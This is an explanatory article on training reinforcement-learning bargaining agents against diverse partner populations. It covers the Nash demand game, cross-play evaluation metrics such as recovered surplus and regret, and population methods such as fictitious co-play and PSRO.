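# Training bargaining agents against diverse partner populations

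## Why separately trained bargainers fail to agree

Bargaining arises when two parties can both gain by agreeing but must decide how to divide the gain. If a seller would accept as little as $8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, they have $2,000 to divide, which economists call the surplus. If they never agree on a price, neither gets any of it. What each side has if the talks fail (the seller keeps the car, the buyer keeps the money) is its disagreement payoff.

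A popular way to teach software agents to bargain is to let each one practise against a copy of itself. The agent and its copy learn to reach deals, but the same agent often fails to reach them with one that another team trained on the same game and by the same method. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical example in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without coordinating first. One remedy is to train each agent against a varied population of partners. The problem this remedy has to fix is easiest to see in a very small game.

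### The Nash demand game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) analyses negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses a move independently and the rules determine the payoffs. In the resulting game, now called the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a fixed total. If the two demands fit within the total, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs, which are zero in what follows.

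Suppose two players are dividing 10 points, and player one demands 7 while player two demands 3. If player one demanded 8, the demands would total 11 and the deal would fail. If player one demanded 6, it would give up a point. Likewise, player two would break the deal by demanding 4 and give up a point by demanding 2. Each demand is therefore a best response to the other, meaning the choice that earns the most against it, and a pair of mutual best responses is a Nash equilibrium.

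The same argument works for 5 and 5, for 3 and 7, and for any other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10. If the players may demand fractions, there are infinitely many such pairs (*Evolutionary Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). There is also a bad equilibrium in which both players demand the whole 10 and get nothing, since neither can do better by changing only their own demand. The table gives the payoffs for three of the possible demands, with player one's payoff first.

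| | Player two demands 3 | Player two demands 5 | Player two demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player one demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player one demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |

The exact divisions run down the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

Learning often leads to the 5 and 5 split that most people would consider obvious, but far from always. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated a population of players who each demand some whole number of slices of a ten-slice cake, with demands that earn more than average spreading over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equal split took over from about 62% of starting points. From other starting points, the population could get stuck in an unequal pattern, for instance with roughly two thirds of the players demanding 4 and one third demanding 6. That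 pattern is stable but wasteful, because two players who demand 6 get nothing when they meet, and two who demand 4 leave 2 slices unclaimed. Everyone averages 4 slices, where an equal split would have given them 5.

### What self-play settles on

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely next time. It does this by adjusting the agent's policy, a rule that gives a probability for each available action based on everything the agent has observed so far.

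At least two parts of training depend on a random number generator, which usually sets the policy's starting values and also drives its early experimentation. The random seed is the number that starts the generator. Two training runs with identical code but different seeds begin with different policies and have different early experiences.

In self-play, developers train or test an agent with copies of itself, or with the partner it trained with. Suppose that early in a run of the demand game, player one asks for a lot and player two for a little. They earn a reward when they demand 7 and 3, but nothing when they demand 7 and 5, which exceeds the 10 available. Each player learns to fit its demand to the other's, and they settle at 7 and 3. With another random seed, they might have settled at 5 and 5. The reward gives them no reason to move from one split to the other, because both splits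 use the full 10.

Cross-play exposes this by pairing policies from separate runs. Suppose three runs end at 7 and 3, at 5 and 5, and at 3 and 7. The table above then shows every pairing, with rows for the run that supplied player one and columns for the run that supplied player two. On the diagonal, each run plays with itself and the pair earns 10 points in total. The other six pairings earn 0, 0, 8, 0, 6 and 8, an average of about 3.7. Three fail because the demands are too high, and the other three reach a deal but leave 2 or 4 points unclaimed.

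*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between the self-play and cross-play averages as the usual sign that agents rely on arbitrary habits from training. In this toy case, the gap is 6.3 points out of 10.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether changing the seed can stand in for two companies' separate engineering, using one training method in one cooperative game. They kept eleven versions of the code that played competently, trained each with eight seeds, and compared partners from the same version with partners from different versions. The average scores were 4.89 and 4.85, respectively, so nearly all of the difficulty already appeared when only the seed differed. But both players in that game share a single score, while two companies might reward their negotiators for different things, a difference that changing the seed can't reproduce.

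### Bargaining conventions

A bargaining convention is a regular way of dividing the surplus, such as "player one gets 7", that works only if the other side expects it too. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions more generally, as features of two agents' joint behaviour that are enough for the agents to know in order to coordinate. Agents earn a high joint return when their conventions are compatible and a low one when their conventions clash. Some adaptive agents can follow several conventions, depending on whom they meet.

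People also have bargaining conventions, and these can differ by region. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 Illinois contracts from a 1995 survey in which a tenant farms a landowner's fields for a share of the crop. The share could in principle be anything, but in the north of the state about 95% of the contracts split the crop in half. In the south, more than half gave the tenant two thirds and another 31% gave three fifths.

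The difference between the regions has an economic basis, unlike a difference between random seeds. Southern soil is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn a comparable return. Within a region, though, custom overrides much of this economic logic. The best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet the same contract covers both. *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that tenants on better Illinois soil kept a sizable part of the extra return from the land itself. Its author suspects that landowners accept this because following the custom saves them from having to haggle.

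A convention can benefit even the side that gets less under it, provided that everyone nearby follows the same one. But when a northern landowner bargains with a southern tenant, each may claim the share that is normal at home, which is half the crop for the landowner and two thirds for the tenant. These claims can't both be met, because they add up to seven sixths of the crop.

### Wanting a deal, but not the same deal

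Separately trained agents also fail to coordinate in games where their interests are identical. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn the full point with their own training partners. They fail with agents from other runs because each run has settled on its own lever. Two players choosing among the nine at random would match only one time in nine.

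Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which trains an agent as though its partner might have shuffled the labels on any interchangeable levers. The best choice is then the 0.9 lever, the only one that isn't interchangeable with another. If two teams both adopt the method, their agents will coordinate without the teams having discussed the levers. Neither team has reason to object, since the choice of lever never favours one player over the other.

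Stastny and colleagues distinguish bargaining problems from pure coordination problems. Both have several efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither party can do better unless the other does worse. The parties in a pure coordination problem don't care which of these they reach, but the parties in a bargaining problem rank them differently, so choosing a rule for selecting an outcome also means choosing who gets more. They still share an interest in reaching one of these outcomes, so a breakdown hurts both of them, even if one held firm.

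Separately trained agents have more trouble agreeing when the game is lopsided. Suppose two players must choose the same one of two options, and both get nothing if they don't. If one option gives them 3 and 2 points and the other gives them 2 and 3, they can toss a coin that both can see, and it is hard to think of an impartial objection. Suppose instead that the first option gives them 4 and 1 and the second gives them 2 and 2. Someone who cares about the total will prefer the first, which gives 5 points against 4, while someone who cares about the worse-off player will prefer the second. A third standard is to maximise the Nash product, which multiplies the two players' gains over disagreement. This favours a coin toss between the options, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 against 4 for either option alone. Two companies could therefore each train an agent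 on a standard that a reasonable person would defend, and the agents could still get nothing. In experiments, Stastny and colleagues found the steepest losses where agents followed different standards.

The equal split looks obvious in the demand game because the game is symmetric. In real negotiations, one side usually moves first, has more to lose, or values the goods differently, so "equal" can mean several things.

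Agents can also fail to agree even when their training builds in no disagreement about fairness. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious outcome to agree on, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated in every pairing. In a repeated version of the 4-and-1 or 2-and-2 game, LOLA had no way to choose between the efficient outcomes, so different runs settled on different ones, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when paired.

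### Deal or No Deal

The demand game is useful for argument, but it is too simple to show much about negotiation. Most experiments on trained bargainers use a richer game called Deal or No Deal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players see the same pool of 5 to 7 items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide it. Each player has private values for the three kinds of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every kind is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. If they don't reach an agreement, both score zero.

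In the original game, the players negotiate in ordinary written English. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) uses a version without the chat, in which the players take turns proposing a complete division, with at most five turns each. Even in this simpler game, the first player could face about 13 trillion distinguishable situations, by the paper's estimate.

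An invented example shows how dividing a pool of items can contain the demand game. The pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. To Ann, the book is worth 1 point, each hat 3 and each ball 1. To Ben, the book is worth 4, each hat 3 and the balls nothing. Ann should get the balls and Ben the book, but they value the hats equally. Ann can take both hats (9 points for her and 4 for Ben), they can take one each (6 and 7), or Ben can take both (3 and 10). All three deals are efficient and total 13 points. If Ann learned in training that the first proposer gets the hats, and Ben learned that players share them, they can trade offers for ten turns without agreeing and both score zero.

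The private values add a difficulty that the demand game lacks. When Ben holds out for both hats, Ann can't tell at once whether he follows a tougher convention or values hats more than she thinks.

### Training against many partners

If an agent fails with unfamiliar partners because it trained with only one, an obvious remedy is to train it with more. The set of policies an agent trains with is its partner population. Developers can build this population in several ways. Fictitious co-play, for example, uses frozen self-play agents and earlier versions of them. Developers then train the agent to perform as well as possible across the whole population, and test whether this worked by pairing it with held-out partners, which take no part in the training.

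*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) argues that without diverse opponents, agents have no incentive to develop a general ability to learn about a partner during play. Varied partners give the agent a reason to adapt, but they don't determine what it will learn. It might learn to infer a partner's convention from the first few offers and change its own demand to fit. Or it might settle on one middling demand that does tolerably well against its training partners and make that demand to everybody. In the one-shot demand game, it can only do the second, because it discovers the partner's convention after the deal is already made or lost. In Deal or No Deal, it has up to five turns of its own in which it could infer an unfamiliar partner's convention, but it might still use a compromise between the conventions it met in training.

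Recovered surplus is the joint gain in cross-play as a share of the joint gain in self-play, with both gains measured from the disagreement payoff. It was 37% for the three runs of the demand game. The value of population training can be measured by how much it raises this figure with partners the agent has never met. The figure should be read alongside the agent's own score, because an agent can raise it while earning little itself. A player one that always demanded 3 would reach a deal with the player two from each of those three runs and recover 80% of the surplus, but it would never earn more than 3 points.

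## Setting the test before training

There are many reasonable ways to score a bargaining agent, and they can rank the same agents differently. Developers who choose the scoring methods and test partners after training may, without quite meaning to, choose ones that make their agent look good. Choosing both before training prevents this and forces developers to say what they want the agent to be robust to.

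### Recovered surplus

The first score is recovered surplus:

recovered surplus = (joint payoff in cross-play − joint disagreement payoff) ÷ (joint payoff in self-play − joint disagreement payoff)

The three earlier runs of the demand game settled on 7 and 3 (run A), 5 and 5 (run B), and 3 and 7 (run C). The table gives the two players' combined points.

| | Player two from A (demands 3) | Player two from B (demands 5) | Player two from C (demands 7) |
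|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one from A (demands 7)** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player one from B (demands 5)** | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **Player one from C (demands 3)** | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The six mixed pairings earn 22 points between them, a mean of 3.67 against 10 in self-play, which gives the 37% mentioned earlier.

The score here depends heavily on who takes which seat. When A is player one and B is player two, they demand 7 and 5 and get nothing. When they swap seats, player one demands 5 and player two demands 3, so they earn 8 between them. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score of two runs as the average over both seatings, which is 4 for A and B. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation test for language models, also has each side speak first in half of the games, since going first may be an advantage in itself.

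Without the subtraction, a high fallback payoff would hide bargaining failures. Suppose each player had an outside offer worth 5 points and the pair bargained over 10 points on top of that. Cross-play pairs would average 13.67 points and self-play pairs 20, a ratio of 68%, even though the agents bargain as badly as before. Subtracting the 10 points each pair would get without a deal returns the ratio to 37%.

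The ratio can also rise because self-play got worse. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a score for the dishes they deliver. In one kitchen, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 103 in self-play and 107 with partners from other seeds, a ratio of 104%. The paper's proposed method scored 246 and 168, a ratio of only 68%, yet its agents did much better with unfamiliar partners. Developers should publish the raw scores next to the ratio.

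Stastny and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the best result the game allows, regardless of what self-play achieved. They also score each outcome under more than one standard of fairness and keep the highest score. In the game whose options pay 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, an agreement on 2 and 2 can then earn full marks, while a count of total points would give it 4 out of 5. Recovered surplus counts total points, so it favours 4 and 1 in that dispute. It also treats a point for one player as equal to a point for the other, which is easier to accept in Deal or No Deal, where the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player.

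### The agent's own payoff

The second score covers the agent's own share. For each partner, it compares the agent with the best response to that partner:

best-response score = (agent's payoff − its disagreement payoff) ÷ (best response's payoff − the same disagreement payoff)

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of this kind for cooperative games. The measure divides the agent's score by what the best response to the same partner achieves, because a low score may only mean that the partner is incompetent. The players in these games share one score, whereas the bargaining version counts only what the agent itself receives.

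Suppose a separately trained agent plays as player one against player two from each of the three runs. The best responses earn 7, 5 and 3 points.

| Player one's demand | Joint points with partners demanding 3, 5 and 7 | Recovered surplus | Mean best-response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 3** | 6, 8, 10 | 80% | 68% |
| **Always 5** | 8, 10, 0 | 60% | 57% |
| **Always 7** | 10, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% |
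| **Whatever the partner leaves** | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 100% |

The agent that always demands 3 gets 43% of the available points against the most modest partner and 60% against the middle one. It still has the highest average percentage of the fixed-demand agents, because it gets all 3 available points against the toughest partner. Developers could also add up the points before dividing, which is equally valid but puts the agent that always demands 5 ahead, with 10 of the 15 available points (67%) compared with 9 (60%) for the agent that always demands 3.

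An agent loses much more by yielding when the partner would have backed down. Suppose players take turns proposing how to divide all 10 points, and a partner opens by claiming 9 but would accept an even split on its next turn. If the agent accepts the first offer, the pair recovers 100% of the surplus, but the agent gets 1 point when it could have had 5, a best-response score of 20%.

The opposite failure is also possible. In the earlier example with the book, hats and balls, suppose Ben accepts any offer. Ann's best response is to take the whole pool, which gives her 10 points and a perfect best-response score. But the book is worth 1 point to her and 4 to him, so leaving it for Ben would have raised their combined score to 13. When Ann takes everything, the pair gets only 77% of that total.

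Even together, the two scores only describe how a negotiation ended. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), which studies language-model negotiators, argues that outcomes can't distinguish using knowledge about a partner strategically from simply accommodating that partner. It adds measures for each turn, such as how far an agent's offers move toward what it believes the partner wants. An easier precaution is to publish the results for each partner separately. The agent that always demands 3 looks perfect against the toughest partner, and only its results with the other two reveal its weakness.

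Anyone can read the best response in the demand game from the table, but in Deal or No Deal, developers have to train an agent to find the best response to each test partner, and the training may not find it. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners, usually estimates the best response by training a separate agent against each test partner, testing every agent with every partner, and keeping the highest score for each partner. Agents trained on varied populations sometimes scored higher than this estimate, probably because practice with many partners teaches skills that are hard to learn from a single difficult one. An estimate that is too low makes every agent look better than it is, so the library's developers raised the estimate whenever another agent beat it.

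### Mean scores and regret

An average score over a set of partners depends on which partners are in the set. If each of the three player twos appears once, always demanding 5 earns the most, with a mean of 3.33 points. If the set has eight partners who demand 3 and one of each of the other two kinds, always demanding 7 earns the most, with a mean of 5.6. Developers could assemble such a set by accident, since many training runs with different seeds may settle on the same convention.

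Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed an average that redundant or weak agents don't distort. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure based on the same idea when they compared 17 training methods in Deal or No Deal. They treat the choice of an agent as a move in a larger game, in which each player picks one agent from the set to bargain on its behalf. They then look for an equilibrium mixture, meaning a set of probabilities for picking agents such that, if the opponent picks that way, no single agent earns more than the mixture itself does. An agent's regret is what it gives up against that mixture:

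regret = highest payoff any agent in the set earns against the mixture − this agent's payoff against the mixture

An agent with zero regret does as well as any other in the set. An opponent that no sensible player would pick has no weight in the mixture, so beating it earns no credit, although it counts fully toward the mean score.

This is difficult because a bargaining game has several equilibria. Suppose the set consists of three agents: one always demands 3, one always demands 5 and one always demands 7, in either seat. There are three equilibria in which both players use the same mixture of these agents: everyone demands 5; 43% demand 3 and 57% demand 7; or 43% demand 3, 17% demand 5 and 40% demand 7. The table compares the mean score with the regret against each mixture.

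| Agent's demand | Mean score against all three | Regret if everyone demands 5 | Regret against the mixture of 3 and 7 | Regret against the mixture of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3.00 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 3.33 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| **7** | 2.33 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Demanding 5 is the best choice against the first mixture and the worst against the second. Li and Wellman acknowledge that regret is sensitive to the choice of equilibrium, and they use the most evenly spread one they can find, to reward agents that cope with a wide range of rational opponents. In this small game that is the third mixture, against which all three agents do equally well. Like the agents, the testers need to agree on one equilibrium, and the game doesn't determine which.

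Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid the choice in *Deviation Ratings* by imagining a mediator who draws a pair of agents at random and recommends one to each player. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who ignores the mediator and always uses that agent. The method sets the mediator's odds so that ignoring the recommendation reduces the player's payoff the most. The rating is unique, and adding copies of an agent doesn't change it. For the demands 3, 5 and 7, the ratings are −2, −2.08 and −2.08, so this method hardly separates the agents either.

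A test of conventions seems more transparent if it lists the conventions an agent should be able to handle and weights each equally, regardless of how many test partners follow it. Regret is still useful for checking that an agent's average score doesn't come from very weak opponents.

### Partners from other seeds and other code

The easiest held-out partners to produce come from the same code with a different random seed, and researchers have mostly used only these. The August 2026 study by Wolski and colleagues found no meaningful difference between partners from other seeds and partners from other versions of the code. That study used Other-Play, the method that picks the 0.9 lever, in a cooperative game called Yokai.

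They began with 22 versions, which differed in details such as the type of neural network, its starting weights and whether the learning rate fell over time. They discarded the eleven that scored poorly in self-play, which seems fair, since a company is unlikely to deploy an agent that fails even with its own training partner. For the other eleven, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was 4.61 to 5.17 with partners from the same version and 4.75 to 4.94 with partners from other versions.

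This is encouraging for cooperative games but less informative about bargaining. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices between interchangeable options, but the two sides of a bargain usually care which convention they follow.

Some training details matter. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studied the bonus that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. In three cooperative games, the size of this bonus had a very large effect on how well independently trained agents played together. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a setting can make all of a method's agents easier to coordinate with even if partners from another version of the code are no harder than partners from the same one. A developer who reports a cross-play figure should report such settings with it.

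Eight seeds make 28 pairs, but pairs that share a seed aren't independent, so treating them as 28 separate results makes the average look more certain than it is. Wolski and colleagues estimated their margins of error from pairings in which each seed appeared only once per version. They also found that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values, so a test with only a few seeds can miss a cluster.

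### Partners further from training

Partners trained by other algorithms are usually a harder test. When Kang and colleagues paired agents from different methods, most of the earlier methods did even worse than they had across seeds. But a partner trained by a different algorithm can still be familiar. Fictitious co-play trains against frozen self-play agents, so its agents may encounter little new in a test set of self-play agents.

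Wang and colleagues show that such a set can mislead. They ranked five training methods by their results in two Overcooked kitchens, first with human players and then with artificial partners. With self-play partners, the rank correlation with the human results was 0.70 in one kitchen and 0.10 in the other (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). In the second kitchen, the method that ranked first with self-play partners ranked fourth with people. The ranking covers only five methods, but partners trained on altered rewards gave much higher correlations, of 0.90 and 1.00.

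Wang and colleagues made those partners by adding bonuses or penalties for particular events to the normal game reward. They then selected partners whose best responses differed, because the same response can be best against two partners who behave differently. In bargaining, a partner who opens at 9 and one who opens at 7 test much the same skill if both soon settle for 5. A better pair would be one trained to maximise total points and another trained to avoid unequal deals. Stastny and colleagues found the largest cross-play losses with this kind of mismatch, and only small losses between agents with the same standard.

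Scripted bargainers follow rules that a programmer wrote, so the tester knows exactly what the agent ought to discover. Li and Wellman used three in Deal or No Deal. One moves at random, a soft one accepts every offer, and a tough one accepts nothing and only proposes divisions that give it the most points possible. An agent can learn to do better even against the tough script. If Ben follows it, he always claims the book and both hats, but he divides the balls at random because they are worth nothing to him. Ann can gain by waiting for an offer that leaves her all three balls.

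Scripted partners may behave in ways that reward-driven training seldom produces, so they are a useful test for an agent trained only with learned partners. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents with learned partners in a version of Overcooked and tested them with scripted ones. Agents meant to adapt from the history of play often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement during play. *ConventionPlay* adds adaptive partners, each trained as a best response to some of the scripted conventions. Each partner can follow only certain conventions, so the agent has to probe to find out which.

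Testing with people comes last because it is expensive and sessions vary. Kang and colleagues had 40 participants each play 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in five kitchens. They hid which method controlled the partner, and varied the order of the methods so that practice wouldn't favour any of them. Scores were generally lower than with artificial partners, which they attributed to differences in the participants' experience. Many researchers instead use models trained to imitate recorded human play, but Wang and colleagues caution that these may not reproduce what people do.

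This order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the soft script is easier to bargain with than almost any trained partner. The game also has to be hard enough. In one of the kitchens Kang and colleagues used, ordinary self-play agents scored 500 with their own partners and 499 with partners from other seeds, so no training method could show much of an advantage there. Developers can check for this beforehand by running ordinary self-play agents through the whole test.

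Developers also need a separate group of partners for tuning, because they usually try many training settings and keep the best. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 combinations of settings per method and game, and compared them using validation partners that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. If it had used the test partners, they would have influenced the choice of agent and no longer fairly represented strangers.

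## Building the population of training partners

Developers need a supply of training partners separate from the test and validation partners. There are three well-established ways to produce them. Fictitious co-play collects partners from independent self-play runs. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adds partners gradually, training each one to do well against those already in the population. League training trains several agents at once, some of them specifically to beat the others.

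Fictitious co-play comes from games in which both players share one score, while league training comes from games in which one player's win is the other's loss. Bargainers both want a deal but compete over its terms, so each method produces different partners in bargaining than in the games it came from.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play for the cooking game Overcooked. Their agents played copies of themselves, but the two sides of a bargain may need different policies, so a bargaining version would save both:

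```
for each of N random seeds:
    train player one and player two together in self-play
    save both at the start, halfway through and at the end
freeze all the saved players
repeat until the agent stops improving:
    give the agent a seat at random
    draw a frozen partner for the other seat at random
    play a game and update only the agent
```

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and the saved copies, called checkpoints, differ in skill. Freezing the partners matters because a partner that is still learning will move toward the agent's habits. When a group learns together in a game with a shared score, its members tend to end up playing the same way.

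Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners for a billion steps each. From each run they kept the untrained agent, the final agent, and the checkpoint whose reward was closest to half the final level, which gave them 96 partners. Training the agent itself took one more run. Each run took three to eight days on one graphics processor, but the partner runs don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

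The checkpoints mattered a great deal. The table gives the average number of dishes delivered per game with and without them. In two of the variants, the partners also had different kinds of neural network.

| Training partners | With a model of human play | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final agents only** | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| **Final agents, varied networks** | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
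| **All three checkpoints** | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| **All three checkpoints, varied networks** | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The last two columns make the checkpoints look somewhat more useful than they are. Two thirds of the unfamiliar self-play agents were themselves untrained or half-trained, so an agent that had practised with such partners had an advantage. The checkpoints also more than doubled the score with the model of human play, which is a fairer test.

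They also helped with real people. In an online study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Participants delivered more dishes with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by learning in a group, or with a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one. It may have adapted to each partner's choice of pot, or it may have learned to use both with any partner.

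Larger populations helped up to a point. Deliveries with the model of human play rose from 8.4 with 4 partner runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Strouse and colleagues warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. One reason is that a population can miss rare conventions. If one run in 20 settles on a particular division, a population of 32 runs has a 19% chance of missing it. If only one run finds it, that run supplies about 3% of the partners.

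Some details of the recipe need changing for bargaining. The pair's joint gain is a better guide than one agent's reward to which checkpoint is halfway to full skill. Half the final reward is a reasonable sign of half the skill when the players share a score, but a bargainer that now earns 3.5 points and will eventually earn 7 might be failing to agree half the time or agreeing every time on worse terms.

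Untrained partners also skew what the agent learns. In the demand game, suppose such a partner names a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. The best reply is to demand 5, which earns 2.5 points on average, so these partners push the agent toward demanding 5 whatever conventions the trained partners follow. In Deal or No Deal, an untrained partner accepts a greedy offer about as readily as a fair one because it hasn't learned what any offer is worth, so the agent does best against it by claiming everything. A third of the population would then reward greedy offers, and the agent would have to learn that the other two thirds don't.

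The largest change from the kitchen task is that following a partner's lead can leave the agent worse off. The agent loses nothing by walking clockwise around the kitchen with a cook who always does so, but it can earn at most 3 from a frozen bargainer that always demands 7, however long they train together. So the agent learns to give way to firm partners and to press soft ones. This is the best it can do against partners that never change, but outside training, some firm partners might change their demands if it resisted.

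### Policy-space response oracles

In fictitious co-play, the partner runs know nothing of each other, so nothing stops them from duplicating one another. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed PSRO, which uses the existing population to decide what to train next:

```
give each player one starting policy
repeat:
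    play the untested pairings and record the average payoffs
    use a solver to choose a mixture of the policies
    for each player:
        train a new policy against partners drawn from the mixture
        freeze it and add it to that player's set
```

The oracle is the learning algorithm that supplies the best response. The solver is a rule that turns the table of payoffs into a probability of meeting each policy. It can give every policy equal weight, put all the weight on the newest one, or compute a Nash equilibrium of the table. Changing the solver alone changes the training partners.

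Lanctot and colleagues used Laser Tag to test a faster variant, which trains a fixed number of levels of policies in parallel. Players score by hitting each other with a beam, so their payoffs are neither shared nor exactly opposed, but the game involves no bargaining. The table gives the two players' combined score on three maps. The ordinary agents learned alongside one partner.

| Map | Ordinary agents, same run | Ordinary agents, different runs | Population-trained, same run | Population-trained, different runs |
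|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small 2** | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| **Small 3** | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| **Small 4** | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

On the hardest map, ordinary agents lost 72% of their score with partners from other runs, while agents trained with ten levels of policies lost 15%. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, since three levels cut the loss to 25% and five cut it to 16%. In two other games, ordinary agents lost about 2% or less with partners from other runs, so there was almost no loss for population training to reduce.

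These results don't guarantee a varied population in a bargaining game. Suppose PSRO begins the demand game with two players who each name a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. The best response to a random demand is 5, so each player adds a policy that always demands 5. That policy scores higher than the random one both against a partner who demands 5 (5 points to 1.5) and against a random partner (2.5 to 1.65), so an equilibrium solver puts all the weight on it. The best response to 5 is also 5, so the population stops growing and neither player ever meets a partner who always demands 7.

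A different solver wouldn't help, because 5 is the best response to any mixture of those two policies. Real training is noisier, and real negotiations are less symmetric. But because PSRO adds better replies to the current population, it may still never add a policy that uses a convention nobody in the population follows. One way around this is to start with policies from several self-play runs.

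Suppose the starting sets contain the demands 3, 5 and 7 for each player. There are now several equilibria, and the solver has to choose one. If it chooses 7 and 3, player one trains only with partners who demand 3, and learns to demand 7. If it chooses 5 and 5, both players train only with partners who demand 5. The choice matters less in a two-player game with strictly opposed payoffs, because every equilibrium is worth the same to a given player. In bargaining, it determines how much each player gets and which demands the learner faces in training.

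Lanctot and colleagues warned that best responses can overfit to one equilibrium when payoffs aren't strictly opposed. As a compromise, they give every policy at least a small chance of appearing as a partner. In a negotiation with several turns, this lets the learner practise with less common partners. In the one-shot demand game, it may make no difference. If 90% of partners demand 5, 5% demand 3 and 5% demand 7, the best reply is still to demand 5.

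### Choosing partners by the Nash product

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, a later version of the paper that estimated the size of Deal or No Deal, added solvers based on bargaining theory. One of them looks for the probabilities of the different pairings that make the Nash product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

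Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' average payoffs under those probabilities, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. The product isn't concave (the graph of a concave function never curves upward), which causes trouble for most standard solvers for problems of this form. Li and colleagues instead maximise its logarithm, log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂), which is concave and largest at the same point.

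The solver starts with equal probabilities for all pairings. At each step, it raises each pairing's probability by an amount proportional to

(player one's payoff in that pairing) ÷ (u₁ − d₁) + (player two's payoff in that pairing) ÷ (u₂ − d₂)

and then moves to the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to one. Dividing by the current gains favours whoever is doing worse. If the players currently gain 8 and 2 points on average, an extra point for player two counts four times as much as one for player one.

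Li and colleagues proved that the solver approaches the maximum, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes that every pairing leaves both players better off than they would be with no deal. Clashing conventions break this assumption, because if one player demands 7 and the other demands 5, both get nothing. The solver can still run if enough other pairings succeed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

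The Nash product also leaves a tie in the demand game. Always splitting 5-5 gives a product of 25, and so does alternating equally between 7-3 and 3-7, because each player then averages 5. A learner would meet only equal splitters in the first case and none in the second. Li and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by spreading probability as evenly as possible, which here gives each of the three efficient pairings a probability of one third.

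That produces a varied set of partners, but the learner doesn't know which one it has drawn. The solver matches a demand of 7 with a demand of 3, whereas the learner has to choose its demand against a partner drawn from the mixture. In the one-shot game its best choice is 5, which fails against every partner who demands 7.

The choice of solver can also build a standard of fairness into training. In the earlier game with options of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, a solver that maximises total points always chooses 4 and 1, whereas one that maximises the Nash product chooses the coin toss between the two options. Two companies that both use PSRO could train their agents with partners that pursue different outcomes if they chose different solvers.

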